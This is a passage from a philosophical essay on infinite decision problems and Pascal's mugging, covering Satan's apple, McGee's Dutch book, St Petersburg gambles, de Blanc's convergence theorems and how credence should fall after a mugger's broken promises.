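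Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden. Either way, she eats the pieces she takes. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) assigns values to the outcomes. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2, the next is a quarter and worth 1/4, and so on, so the whole apple is worth 1. Expulsion is worth −10.

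Satan asks Eve to consider piece 1. She will take either finitely or infinitely many of the other pieces. If she takes finitely many, adding piece 1 does not get her expelled. If she takes infinitely many, God will expel her anyway. In both cases she gains 1/2 by taking piece 1, so taking it is the dominant option, meaning the one that is better whatever else happens. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Taking none would have left her with 0.

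Suppose first that she must choose all the pieces at once. Then, according to Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan's argument fails, because rationality requires an agent to choose dominant options only when there are finitely many choices. For example, if one pair of trousers improves every outfit, the best outfit must include it. That reasoning assumes that there is a best outfit, but Eve has no best selection of pieces, because adding one more piece improves any finite selection. She should take a large finite number. The first ten pieces already give her more than 99.9 per cent of the apple.

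Suppose Satan offers the pieces one after another, faster and faster, and Eve is sure that her choice about one piece doesn't affect her choices about the others. She might declare at the start that she will take a million pieces and then stop. But when piece 1,000,001 arrives, taking it is still better than refusing it, and nothing forces her to do what she declared. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is then rationally required to take every piece, which gets her expelled.

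To make this easier to believe, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. No adviser can affect what the others do, so each should recommend taking their own piece. An adviser might reason that the others probably think alike, so refusing would be good evidence that they refuse too. Evidential decision theory counts such evidence as a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reason because they are causal decision theorists, who count only what an act brings about.

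Eve lacks the power to bind herself, which means fixing her future choices now so that she cannot reconsider them. If she could bind herself to take only the first million pieces, she would have nearly all the apple and keep her place in the Garden. People who lack this power may come to ruin, and the paper describes them as "punished, not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". The paper draws the same lesson from a series of bets devised by the philosopher Vann McGee, each of which is favourable but which together guarantee a loss.

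### Whether binding is an excuse

Meacham thinks this defence of decision theory is too weak. If Eve can bind herself, she has extra options and so faces a different problem. The fact that she would be fine in that problem doesn't justify a theory whose recommendations ruin her in the original one. He points out that omniscience would also be useful, but that doesn't excuse a theory's bad recommendations for people who lack it.

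Meacham replies to this excuse by constructing a decision rule that works without binding. The excuse might work if no such rule existed. His "cohesive" decision theory tells an agent to do whatever its initial beliefs and values would have favoured binding itself to do. It permits Eve to stop after a million pieces even though nothing forces her to.

The drawback is that Eve must sometimes refuse a piece that would only benefit her at that moment. Arntzenius and colleagues judge rationality by single choices, since these are all anyone ever faces, and they consider a person who makes each one correctly beyond criticism. Meacham's rule puts the plan first, and the case for doing so seems strong here because Eve knows from the beginning where her individually correct choices will lead.

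In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) attribute the problem to what they call discontinuity at infinity. With Meacham's numbers, taking the first n pieces of the apple is worth 1 − 1/2^n, so each extra piece adds value and the total approaches 1. But the limit of these plans is taking the whole apple, which is worth −9.

They compare this to preferences that run in a circle, like those of the professor who kept paying to swap contracts and ended up with the original one. Suppose Eve plans to take everything. She would pay to switch to taking only piece 1, then pay a little to add piece 2, then a little less to add piece 3. After infinitely many changes, she is back to her original plan and has paid for every change. Yet her preferences have no obvious fault. Bartha and colleagues consider whether she can be rescued by binding, or by a model of deliberation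 in which she revises her expectations about her own choices as she thinks. They conclude that if neither works, money-pump arguments are invalid, because an agent can be open to a pump without being irrational. That would also weaken the complaint against Pascal's victim.

The philosopher Andrew Bacon has described sequences of problems in which a person can respond rationally to any one problem but not to all of them. A simple example is a queue of muggers with no first member. They come one minute after noon, half a minute after, a quarter of a minute after and so on, so infinitely many come before any given one. They reward only the agent's first payment, and reward it more the earlier it comes. At each mugging the agent should pay if it has not paid before, and otherwise refuse. If it never pays, it was wrong every time. If it ever pays correctly, it had not paid before, so it was wrong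 to refuse the earlier muggers. Eve can make every choice correctly, but this agent must make at least one mistake.

### A million muggers and no more

An agent whose purse holds infinitely many numbered notes can be in Eve's position. Suppose that each mugger before noon demands the lowest-numbered note left in the purse, and that the first mugger's promise is worth half a life in expectation, the second's a quarter, and so on. Together, the promises are worth one life in expectation. After noon, the agent hopes to use the money in its purse to save many more.

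Whatever the agent does about the other muggers, it does better to pay this one, because paying adds a chance of saving someone and doesn't change how many notes it has left. If it pays only finitely many others, it will have infinitely many notes either way, and if it pays infinitely many others, it will have none either way. So it pays them all, and at noon it has nothing left.

If the agent paid the first million muggers and then stopped, it would secure almost the whole expected benefit and still have infinite money. But it has the same reasons to pay the next mugger as it had to pay the millionth, except that the prize is smaller, and the note still costs it nothing. Unlimited computation lets the agent make SebastianG's projection perfectly, but it can still pay, because refusing one mugger does not stop it from paying the rest. To stop, it needs either a way to bind itself or a rule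 like Meacham's, which makes single choices follow a plan.

The agent could bind itself by giving the purse to a trustee with orders to release no more than a million notes. If muggers knew about the commitment, it might also deter them from asking. But the trustee would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues, crediting Jamie Dreier, point out that if Eve has an independent chance of even one in ten million of giving in each time she is offered another piece, she will almost surely give in infinitely often. A trustee with the same weakness would empty the purse.

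If the muggers let the agent choose its notes, it can solve the problem more easily by paying them all with even-numbered notes. It never has a reason to change this policy, since paying with an odd note would gain it nothing more. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Fred must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he only needs to form an intention at the start and keep to it.

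Even this policy can fail if the agent occasionally slips. Norton considers an urn that gains one ball and loses one at each stage. If the older ball is the one removed only once in a thousand stages on average, the urn still ends up empty with probability 1. The same is true of the purse if the agent absent-mindedly hands over its lowest-numbered note on average once in a thousand muggings. After 100 such slips, notes 1 to 100 are all gone, and infinitely many slips will almost surely occur before noon.

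## Good bets that add up to a certain loss

The earlier agents lost all their money by handing over the wrong notes. Even when money has no serial numbers, the right bets can guarantee that an agent loses. In "An airtight Dutch book" (1999), the philosopher Vann McGee described an infinite series of bets on a single coin. An expected-utility maximiser finds each bet favourable, but anyone who accepts them all loses a dollar however the coin lands.

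### McGee's series

In Arntzenius and colleagues' version, a stranger tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. Each bet wins if the first tails comes on a particular toss, loses if it comes one toss earlier, and is void otherwise. No toss comes before the first, so Bet 1 loses only if the coin never lands tails. The dollars stand for units of utility, so they don't matter less as the agent gets richer.

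| Bet | Loss | Loses if the first tails is on | Gain | Wins if the first tails is on | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | no toss | $3 | toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 | toss 1 | $9 | toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 | toss 2 | $21 | toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 | toss 3 | $45 | toss 4 | $0.0625 |

After bet 1, each loss is twice the previous loss plus $2, and each gain is twice the previous gain plus $3. Bet 1 has an even chance of winning $3 and zero probability of losing. From bet 2 onwards, winning is half as likely as losing, but the gain is more than twice the loss. Bet 2, for example, has a 1/4 chance of winning $9 and a 1/2 chance of losing $4, so its expected value is 9/4 − 4/2, or 25 cents.

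An agent that accepts every bet loses a dollar however the coin lands. If the first tails comes on toss 3, for example, bet 3 wins 21 dollars, bet 4 loses 22, and the rest are void. If it comes on any other toss, one bet likewise wins and the next loses a dollar more than that bet won. If the coin never lands tails, bet 1 loses a dollar and the rest are void.

The first N bets together have an expected value of 2 − 1/2^N dollars, which rises towards $2 as N grows. The expected values of all the bets therefore add up to $2, but the expected value of their total is −$1. For a finite number of bets, the two calculations always agree.

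If the agent stops after 20 bets, it loses one dollar if tails comes up in the first 19 tosses, which is almost certain. If the first tails comes on toss 20, which has a one in 1,048,576 chance, it wins 3,145,725 dollars. So no finite part of the series is a certain loss. In effect, the agent has paid a dollar for a one-in-a-million chance of three million dollars, which is a small Pascal's mugging. Every further bet roughly doubles the prize and halves the chance of winning it, so the prize always adds about three dollars to the expected value. If the series never ends, there is no last bet to win, so the agent loses its dollar with no chance of the prize.

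SebastianG's ideal agent projects a series of deals to its limit, so it would rightly refuse the whole series. But that method gives it no reason to refuse the first 20 or even the first million bets.

### Who is at fault

McGee concluded that a rational agent's utility must have an upper limit. If it does, the stakes cannot keep doubling, so no one can build the series of bets.

Arntzenius and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, that Dutch book arguments have "no force whatsoever in infinite cases". A Dutch book is supposed to reveal a fault because someone who finds each bet favourable seems committed to finding the whole package favourable. They accept this for finite packages but deny it for infinite ones, since Eve could rightly want each piece of Satan's apple without wanting all of them. An agent that must choose among McGee's bets all at once should, like Eve, take some large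 finite number of them.

They also wanted to leave room for people like their Methuselah, who will give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough extension to his life. His preferences seem coherent, but only an unbounded utility function can represent them. They blame infinite sums for the trouble. If friends numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on stand in an endless line, and friend n hands n dollars to friend n − 1, everybody ends up a dollar richer, although no money has come in from outside and nobody has gambled.

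Yudkowsky took their side on LessWrong. The payoff of McGee's infinite series is not the limit of the payoffs of its finite parts, so he saw no reason why the best decision about the whole series should be the limit of good decisions about the parts. He would take the first 3^^^3 bets and stop. He compared the puzzle to being offered any whole number of dollars you name. You could always have named a larger number, but it doesn't follow that you should leave with nothing, or that there is a limit to how much you can value.

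Krishnaswami objected in the comments that this gives up too much. He argued that the expectation of a sum has to equal the sum of the expectations, or choosing by expected value will not lead to the best action. He thought Yudkowsky was calling himself a Bayesian while accepting Dutch books as rational. Yudkowsky answered that an upper limit on utility would not help. If utility can never exceed one dollar's worth, someone can still offer the agent 50 cents today, 75 if it waits until tomorrow, 87.5 if it waits another day, and so on, and the agent will wait forever.

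Yudkowsky is right that a limit does not remove every infinite trap. The apple trap also survives one, since all of Eve's payoffs lay between −10 and 1. But a limit does remove McGee's trap, and Lopez-Wild explains why in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*. In his version of the series, every bet has an expected value of one pound, so the first N together have an expected value of N pounds, but taking all of them still loses one pound. He contrasts this with a theorem from unpublished lecture notes by the statistician David Freedman. According to the theorem, a series of bets whose running total always stays within some fixed limit can trap an agent only if the agent's credences violate countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true.

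So an agent with well-behaved credences can safely take infinitely many bets if the stakes are limited. This counts against the claim that Dutch books prove nothing in infinite cases. Lopez-Wild adds that real betting always involves a fixed amount of cash. SebastianG's agent is an exception, because its unlimited resources let the stakes grow without end.

### A certain loss in two trades

An agent with unbounded utility is fairly safe from McGee's series, since nobody can offer it infinitely many bets. But with the right kind of prizes, it can also lose for certain in two trades.

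Arntzenius and colleagues describe a lottery ticket, A, that pays $1 with probability 1/8, $2 with probability 7/32 and $4 with probability 21/128. Each further doubling of the prize is three quarters as likely as the one before, so the expected prize is infinite. Before the draw, the lottery officials offer to exchange A for another ticket, B, for one cent. B will be worth twice as much as A with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7, except that if A is worth $1, B is worth $2. Whatever A turns out to be worth, B is worth at least 8/7 as much on average, so the owner pays the cent.

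The officials have chosen the probabilities so that the reverse also holds. Whatever B turns out to be worth, A is worth at least 8/7 as much on average. The owner therefore pays another cent to swap back to ticket A. This is a money pump in the full sense, and the officials can repeat it.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) tells a similar story about the St Petersburg gamble, an eighteenth-century puzzle. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although the prize is always finite. Lin values every dollar equally and has a ticket for this gamble. A stranger across town offers her $100 to exchange it for a ticket on a different coin. The trip costs $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's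 coin has already landed and that his ticket is worth $16. Her own ticket, still undecided, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid.

Lin loses money even when she can foresee what she will do. In another version, the stranger is on his way to tell her what her ticket is worth, and she can pay $50 to keep him away. She knows that any result will disappoint her and that she will then pay him $100 to swap tickets. Since that would be worse than losing $50, she pays him to stay away, even though she could have heard the news, kept her ticket and paid nothing.

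This is harder to excuse than McGee's series. Eve could say that every plan open to her was worse than some other plan, but Lin cannot, because staying at home was better than what she did and no other plan was sure to beat staying at home. Arntzenius and colleagues could still defend Lin as they defended Eve, by judging each choice separately. Russell and Isaacs reply that this defence does not depend on infinity. If it works for Lin, it also works for people who break the ordinary rules of expected utility theory and lose money in finite games. Anyone who uses those losses to argue for maximising expected utility should worry about Lin's losses too.

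Lin breaks a rule that Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It says that if you will prefer one option to another after learning the answer to some question, whatever the answer is, you should prefer it already, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. The St Petersburg ticket conflicts with this rule because it is better than every prize it could pay. The ticket is equivalent both to a lottery over its prizes and to a lottery that replaces each prize with a fresh ticket of the same kind. Each fresh ticket is better than the prize it replaces, so the rule implies that the second lottery is better than the first, and therefore that the ticket is better than itself.

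Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, published related impossibility results for unbounded utilities on LessWrong in 2022. He also starts with a sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, and combines them into an infinite lottery. Preferences over such lotteries then conflict with a dominance principle, under which replacing parts of a lottery with better parts cannot make the lottery worse.

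Russell and Isaacs rule out only an endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. Bostrom's Pascal accepts such a sequence because his utility is unbounded. Russell and Isaacs still allow for infinite value, so someone may coherently think that a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park.

Ord (2025) is more hopeful about giving such gambles a value. In his hyperreal system, the St Petersburg ticket is worth log₂(ω), rounded down, which is infinite but far smaller than ω. A guaranteed prize of that value would be a fair exchange for the ticket. Ord treats this as a difficulty, and Russell and Isaacs show how serious it is. The ticket always pays a finite amount, so any guaranteed infinite prize is certain to beat it. Any system of infinite numbers that gives the ticket the same value as such a prize therefore implies that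 the prize is no better than a ticket it is certain to beat.

### When expected utility does not exist

McGee's victim can calculate what each bet is worth, but de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that an agent with unbounded utility may be unable to value anything.

His agent does not know the rule by which its environment responds to its actions. It gives a positive probability to every rule that a computer program could carry out and that fits its observations so far, for example by Solomonoff induction. The expected utility of an action is then an infinite sum with one term for each hypothesis. Each term is the hypothesis's probability multiplied by the utility the action would bring if the hypothesis were true. If the utility function is computable and unbounded, infinitely many of these terms have an absolute value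 of at least 1, so the sum does not converge.

The proof depends on how quickly the outputs of computer programs can grow. Let B(n) be the largest output from any program numbered up to n. No computable function stays above B. Suppose one did, and call it F. Some program could then find its own number, p, and output F(p). Since B(p) is at least as large as the output of program p, it would be at least F(p), which is a contradiction. The probabilities, however, shrink no faster than some computable function. The agent therefore meets, infinitely often, a hypothesis whose utility is at least 1 divided by its probability, so the product of the two is at least 1.

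Yudkowsky's worry about 3^^^^3 had the same source, since a short description can specify enormous stakes. But de Blanc's theorem applies even without a mugger, because the troublesome hypotheses are already present when the agent considers refusing to pay, or tying its shoes. The agent cannot compare paying with refusing, so it has no reason to choose either.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes forever and compares whole policies. If its utility depends on what it perceives and has no upper limit, every policy has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined. If there is no lower limit either, every policy's expected utility is undefined. Experience does not help. A hypothesis that has predicted all the evidence so far is at least as probable as it was at the start, so the terms that cause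 the trouble remain.

This counts against SebastianG's claim that mugging is a problem only for agents with limited resources and computation, because even an agent with unlimited computation cannot calculate an expected utility that does not exist.

De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid the problem. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or it could care about the world itself and not only about its perceptions, in which case the theorem does not apply. It could also have a utility function that no program can compute. For example, it might value its experiences by the length of the shortest program that could produce them. Its utility would be unbounded, but its expected utility would be finite because experiences that need a long program are correspondingly improbable. Few people want to live by a measure that assigns little value to any outcome that is easy to describe. De Blanc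 thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Treating tiny chances as zero, as many people would rather do, can lead to almost certain loss when a bet is repeated. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Gwern's friend ignored a one-in-twenty chance and staked a fortune against a penny on a twenty-sided die. If he plays 100 times, the chance that he loses the fortune is over 99 per cent. A lower threshold would not protect him, because his opponent can use a die with more sides.

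He might still win his penny in any one game, but a small change turns this into a Dutch book, where he is certain to lose. Suppose his opponent offers him twenty bets on a single roll, one for each face. Each bet pays him a penny unless its face comes up, in which case it costs him a fortune. Each bet looks to him like a free penny, but if he takes all twenty, he wins 19 pennies and loses a fortune whichever face comes up. His protection against muggers has therefore exposed him to a certain loss, which the muggers could never impose.

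The rule is also hard to state. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) points out that an even chance of ten happy years could count as one likely outcome or as a huge number of unlikely ones, depending on how finely we describe the years. The paper constructs a better version, which ignores only the extreme best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties, but this version still has odd results near its threshold. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. And if the threshold is 0.00001, a mugger who raises the agent's credence to 0.000011 can again get anything he wants by promising enough.

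### Putting a limit on utility

Suppose that nothing could improve the agent's situation by more than M units of utility. The agent should then refuse to give up c units unless its credence in the mugger is at least c/M. In Gwern's example, M is 20 billion and c is 20, so the agent's credence must be at least one in a billion. A mugger who is believable enough can still succeed, but one who falls below the threshold can't make up for it by promising more.

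This protection depends on the price, c. For the agent with infinite money and no use for the surplus, c is zero, so c/M is also zero and the limit does not help.

Gwern worries that an immortal agent would one day reach the limit of its utility and starve because nothing was left worth doing. That would not happen if utility approached the limit without reaching it. With a utility of 1 − e^(−x) for x happy years, for example, another year is always an improvement. But the improvements soon become negligible, which is a more serious problem.

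Beckstead and Thomas show this with a story in which you are on your deathbed. God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, your ticket gives you 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and you die that night.

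Every exchange looked good, but the result is terrible. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must have one of three features:

- Recklessness: the theory recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite gain.
- Timidity: at some point, no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
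- Intransitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

An expected-utility maximiser is reckless if its utility is unbounded and timid if its utility is bounded. Anyone who would pay Pascal's mugger at any credence, however low, if the prize were big enough is reckless.

Timidity has some strange consequences. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life would take you very close to the limit, and you must choose between two bets on a fair coin. One gives you 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A timid agent can prefer the first bet to avoid the extra second. Also, if the limit applies to the value of the whole world, and long-dead civilisations in other galaxies were happy enough, relieving poverty on Earth adds almost no value.

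Timidity does not eliminate long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that the records of its happy past are forged. If the past was happy, the world is already near the limit of value and helping everyone alive adds very little, whereas forged records would leave plenty of room for improvement. A timid planner might therefore choose a policy that helps a few people, and only if the records are forged, over one that would almost certainly help everyone.

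Lin's ticket illustrates one problem with recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected utility, ranks some gamble like hers above every one of the gamble's outcomes, unless the theory violates an even more basic dominance principle. Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinity. If some large finite prize makes a tiny chance worth taking, an infinite prize must too, so a reckless agent prefers any chance of living forever to any guaranteed finite number of happy years.

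Beckstead and Thomas do not say which feature to accept. If certain losses were the only test, bounded utility would clearly be the best choice. It protects an agent from McGee's bets, the lottery officials and Lin's stranger, whereas intransitive preferences would expose the agent to the dean who charged a professor for swapping contracts. But there are strong objections to what bounded utility makes an agent want. A planner who cares less about poverty because of happy lives in another galaxy loses no money, but most of us would say that the planner's values are wrong.

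Tarsney (2026) continues the dispute in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, which considers the same choice for moral decisions and calls the two sides fanaticism (roughly, recklessness) and anti-fanaticism. Ord suspects that a better theory of infinity may not solve the problem, since the problem already arises with large finite prizes. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, proposes that we stop using decision theory when the values become huge, since people managed without it for most of history. That may be sensible for us, but it leaves open what an ideal agent should do in those cases.

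### What an ordinary mugging lacks

An ordinary mugging is not a Dutch book, because the mugger might keep his promise. To make the loss certain, he would have to change the deal. He could copy McGee and make each new bet take back the winnings of the last, but he would have to offer infinitely many bets. If he stopped after 20, he would risk owing more than three million dollars. He could also copy the lottery officials and sell tickets whose expected value is infinite. Both schemes work even if he is honest and the victim knows everything the mugger knows.

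Pascal's mugger relies on Pascal not knowing his intentions, but Pascal can guess them better once a few muggers have failed to return.

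## The same offer made again after it has failed

An agent that counts the price as a loss needs some reason to think the mugger will deliver. SebastianG's second claim is that an ideal agent soon no longer has one. On this account, the agent projects how its credence and the promised payoff will change over many repetitions, and stops paying. Broken promises lower an agent's credence, but they can do so very quickly or very slowly, and the mugger can respond to each failure with a bigger promise.

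### Two agents with the same credence

Suppose a mugger asks for 5 dollars today and promises 10 million dollars tomorrow, and the agent values every dollar equally. The agent breaks even if its credence that the mugger will deliver is 5 divided by 10 million, or one in 2 million. Its credence is one in a million, so the promise is worth 10 dollars to it, and it pays. The mugger does not deliver, and the next day he makes the same offer.

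The agent's beliefs now should depend on its earlier beliefs about how often the mugger delivers. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about an unknown rate with a beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, work roughly like counts of successes and failures already seen. The credence that the next attempt will succeed starts at a/(a + b) and falls to a/(a + b + n) after n failures in a row.

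A patient agent thinks each delivery is an independent rare event, like a lottery win. Its a is 1 and its b is 999,999, which makes it 99 per cent sure that the mugger delivers between once in 100 million times and once in 100,000. It expects each payment to fail, so it learns almost nothing from a failure. After n failures its credence is 1/(1,000,000 + n), which reaches the break-even level only after a million payments.

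A suspicious agent thinks that this mugger almost surely never delivers, though there is a slight chance that he is fairly reliable. Its a is 0.000001 and its b is 1. It starts with practically the same credence as the patient agent, but a single failure halves that credence to just below the break-even level, so the agent pays only once.

| | Patient agent | Suspicious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Credence at the first offer | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,001 |
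| Credence after one failure | 1 in 1,000,001 | 1 in 2,000,001 |
| Payments before it refuses | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Total loss if nobody delivers | $5,000,000 | $5 |
| Credence after a delivery on the first try | about 1 in 500,000 | about 1 in 2 |

So two agents with the same credence in a promise can respond differently when it fails. An agent that is unsure whether the mugger is a fraud learns faster from the failure than one that is unsure whether it will be lucky.

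The patient agent is acting reasonably given its own beliefs. At the start, it thought a million payments had an even chance of bringing at least one delivery, which would have covered the 5 million dollars twice. The suspicious agent would have put that chance at about one in 70,000.

Suspicion seems the better attitude toward a mugger who claims magical powers. A reader of *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post about Bostrom's version, imagined a game that players win 99.99 per cent of the time if anyone can win it. Someone who doubts that it is winnable could play forever and never win. One loss cuts that player's credence that the game is winnable about 10,000-fold. A man who could conjure up 10 million dollars yesterday could presumably do it today, so his failure yesterday is strong evidence that he can't.

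The suspicious agent might still pay more than once if it considered future offers. If the mugger delivered on the first try, the agent's credence would rise to about one half, and each later offer would then be worth about 5 million dollars to it. If it expects 1,000 offers, its best plan is to keep paying until 44 have failed, at a cost of 220 dollars. Looking ahead, which SebastianG's agent does very well, can therefore make an agent slower to give up.

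Neither agent learns anything unless it can see that the mugger has failed. In Yudkowsky's version, the mugger threatens people in a simulation that the victim cannot observe. If the victim pays, nothing visible happens whether or not the threat was real, so the same threat is just as credible the next day. A mugger who promises rewards can also hide his failure by setting them far enough in the future. If a different mugger comes each day, yesterday's failure makes today's offer less credible only to the extent that the agent thinks muggers are alike.

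### A bigger prize after every failure

Bostrom's mugger first offers to double Pascal's money, then to multiply it by ten, and then by 2,000. A mugger who has broken his word can raise his offers in the same way. SebastianG's agent is supposed to stop dealing as its credence approaches zero and the payoff approaches infinity, but the limit of the expected payoff, which is the product of the two, depends on how fast each changes.

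If every earlier promise has failed, the suspicious agent's credence in the kth offer is about one in k million. We assume for now that the agent finds a large promise no harder to believe than a small one. The mugger can raise the prize in different ways.

| Prize on offer k | Prize on the 10th offer | What the 10th promise is worth | As the offers continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million × √k | $31.6 million | $3.16 | falls towards zero |
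| $10 million × k | $100 million | $10 | stays at $10 |
| $10 million × 2^(k−1) | $5.12 billion | $512 | grows without limit |

In every row, the credence approaches zero and the prize approaches infinity. At a price of 5 dollars, the agent in the top row pays three times and is indifferent about paying a fourth time. In the other rows, it pays forever. If the mugger doubles the prize each time, the agent becomes more eager to pay after each broken promise, so SebastianG's second claim is false for this agent.

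The obvious reply is that the agent should consider a payout of 5 billion dollars less likely than one of 10 million. Whether it then stops paying depends on how much less likely it considers the larger payout.

### Three rates of shrinking

In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Gwern considers credence that shrinks more slowly than the prize grows, faster than it grows, or in proportion to it.

If the agent's probability that the mugger will pay shrinks more slowly than the promised prize grows, a rejected mugger only has to raise the prize until the agent accepts. The agent trusts him less after each broken promise, but he can make up for this by promising a still larger prize.

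If an agent's credence in a promise shrinks faster than the prize grows, huge promises are worth almost nothing to it, but the mugger can split a huge promise into smaller ones. Gwern imagines a mugger who wants 20 dollars and asks for a penny 2,000 times instead. Suppose the agent's credence in a promise of N dollars is 1,000/N². It gives a promise of 20 million dollars one chance in 400 billion, so it refuses to pay 20 dollars for it. It gives a promise of 10,000 dollars one chance in 100,000, which makes the promise worth ten cents, so it pays a penny. After 2,000 such deals, it has paid 20 dollars for promises totaling 20 million dollars.

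This is less foolish than it looks, because far more people have 10,000 dollars than have 20 million. But the agent forgets that a man who promises 10,000 dollars 2,000 times will owe 20 million. If it judged each new promise by the mugger's total debt, the mugger would gain nothing by splitting the offer.

Gwern adds that learning does not stop the mugging, because if the agent halves its credence after a day of failures, the mugger can return and ask for half as much each time. But if he can make only a fixed number of offers a day, he takes half as much each day as the day before, and his total never exceeds twice what he took on the first day.

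Gwern prefers credence that shrinks in exact proportion to the prize, which means raising the prize achieves nothing. Gwern thinks that splitting the prize also achieves nothing, and that the agent's losses are finite because each failure lowers its estimate until it refuses the offer.

The point about splitting is wrong if credence depends on the prize alone. Suppose the agent gives a promise of N dollars a credence of 10/N, for N above 10. Every such promise is then worth 10 dollars to the agent. It refuses to pay 20 dollars for a promise of 20 million, but it will accept the same deal split into 2,000 promises of 10,000 dollars for a penny each. To prevent this, its credence would have to depend on the price too, so that it believed a mugger more the more he charged. Yudkowsky noticed a similar oddity in giving a promise to save N lives a credence of 1/N. Someone who does this expects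 to save one life whatever N is, and so can bargain for a promise of fewer lives for a penny without losing anything in expectation.

The losses can also grow without limit if the mugger keeps lowering his price. After n failures, the suspicious agent values his promise at about 10/(n + 1) dollars, so he can charge just under $10, then just under $5, then $3.33 and so on. The total has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that a million muggings would bring him only about $144. Against the patient agent, the same method would bring in nearly $7 million.

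### When failure makes the agent more confident

Gwern also describes a world in which the agent's credence should rise with each failure. A perverse god controls most of the universe's utility and sends out a fixed number of muggers, exactly one of whom will deliver. If there are 1,000 muggers, the agent starts with a credence of 1 in 1,000 that the first will deliver. After 900 failures, its credence in the next mugger is 1 in 100, and after 999 it is certain that the last one will deliver.

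Gwern thinks this is a weak objection, since there might equally be no guarantee that anyone delivers, and the odds would then get worse as the muggers ran out. The odds that any delivery is still to come would get worse, but the odds that the next mugger delivers would improve. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the god exists and a 50% chance that all 1,000 muggers are frauds. It gives the first mugger one chance in 2,000. Each failure makes the god less likely to exist, but it also leaves fewer muggers who could be the honest one, and the second effect is slightly stronger. After 999 failures, the agent gives the last mugger one chance in 1,001. If the price is low enough for the agent to pay the first mugger, it will pay all of them.

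Few people have any reason to believe in such a god. But the example shows that even a perfectly calculating agent need not become more doubtful each time a mugger fails.

### Reasons to doubt a larger promise

Credence is supposed to track what is true, so even if a rule keeps the agent's money safe, the agent still needs a reason to think that larger promises are less likely to be kept.

When Yudkowsky first posted the problem, the economist Robin Hanson suggested what writers on LessWrong call a leverage penalty. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others. If a mugger threatens 20 quadrillion people, as in Gwern's example, at most a handful of people in that universe could save them by paying five dollars. Before seeing any evidence, the agent should therefore give itself a chance of about one in 20 quadrillion of being one of that handful, which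 cancels the size of the threat.

Gwern objects that the penalty would apply to ordinary problems too. Trillions of people may live in the coming millennia, and stopping global warming now would affect them all. The penalty seems to imply that our chance of stopping it is about one in trillions, which is far too pessimistic.

*Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, a survey of proposed cut-offs, discusses a story in which Yudkowsky pushed the objection further. A mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of a googol, which is itself 10^100). When the victim scoffs, the mugger tears open the sky, but the victim still refuses to believe him. Overcoming odds of a googolplex to one would take about a googol bits of evidence, far more than human senses could supply, and a hallucination would always be a more likely explanation.

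Yudkowsky also gave a partial answer, which is that the victim does not have to believe the mugger in order to pay him. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely to appear when the mugger is honest, seeing it makes his claim a billion times more probable. The claim is still extremely improbable, but the expected number of lives saved rises from about one to about a billion, so the victim should hand over the five dollars. An agent that reasons this way responds to evidence and ignores the size of the promise. A mugger's failure is evidence against him, and he cannot offset it by promising to save more lives.

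The penalty protects agents only against offers whose stakes involve many people. But Bostrom's mugger promises Pascal more days of his own life. This offer doesn't put Pascal in an improbably special position among many people, so it is unclear why 1,000 quadrillion days should be less likely than a million by any particular factor.

Peter Baumann's *Counting on numbers* (2009), a reply to Bostrom, applies directly to Pascal's case. Like Hiller and Hasan's Pascal, Baumann compares stating a credence before hearing the prize to going first in a contest to name the higher number. According to Gwern, Baumann finds it "extremely implausible" that this credence should be independent of what the mugger then promises.

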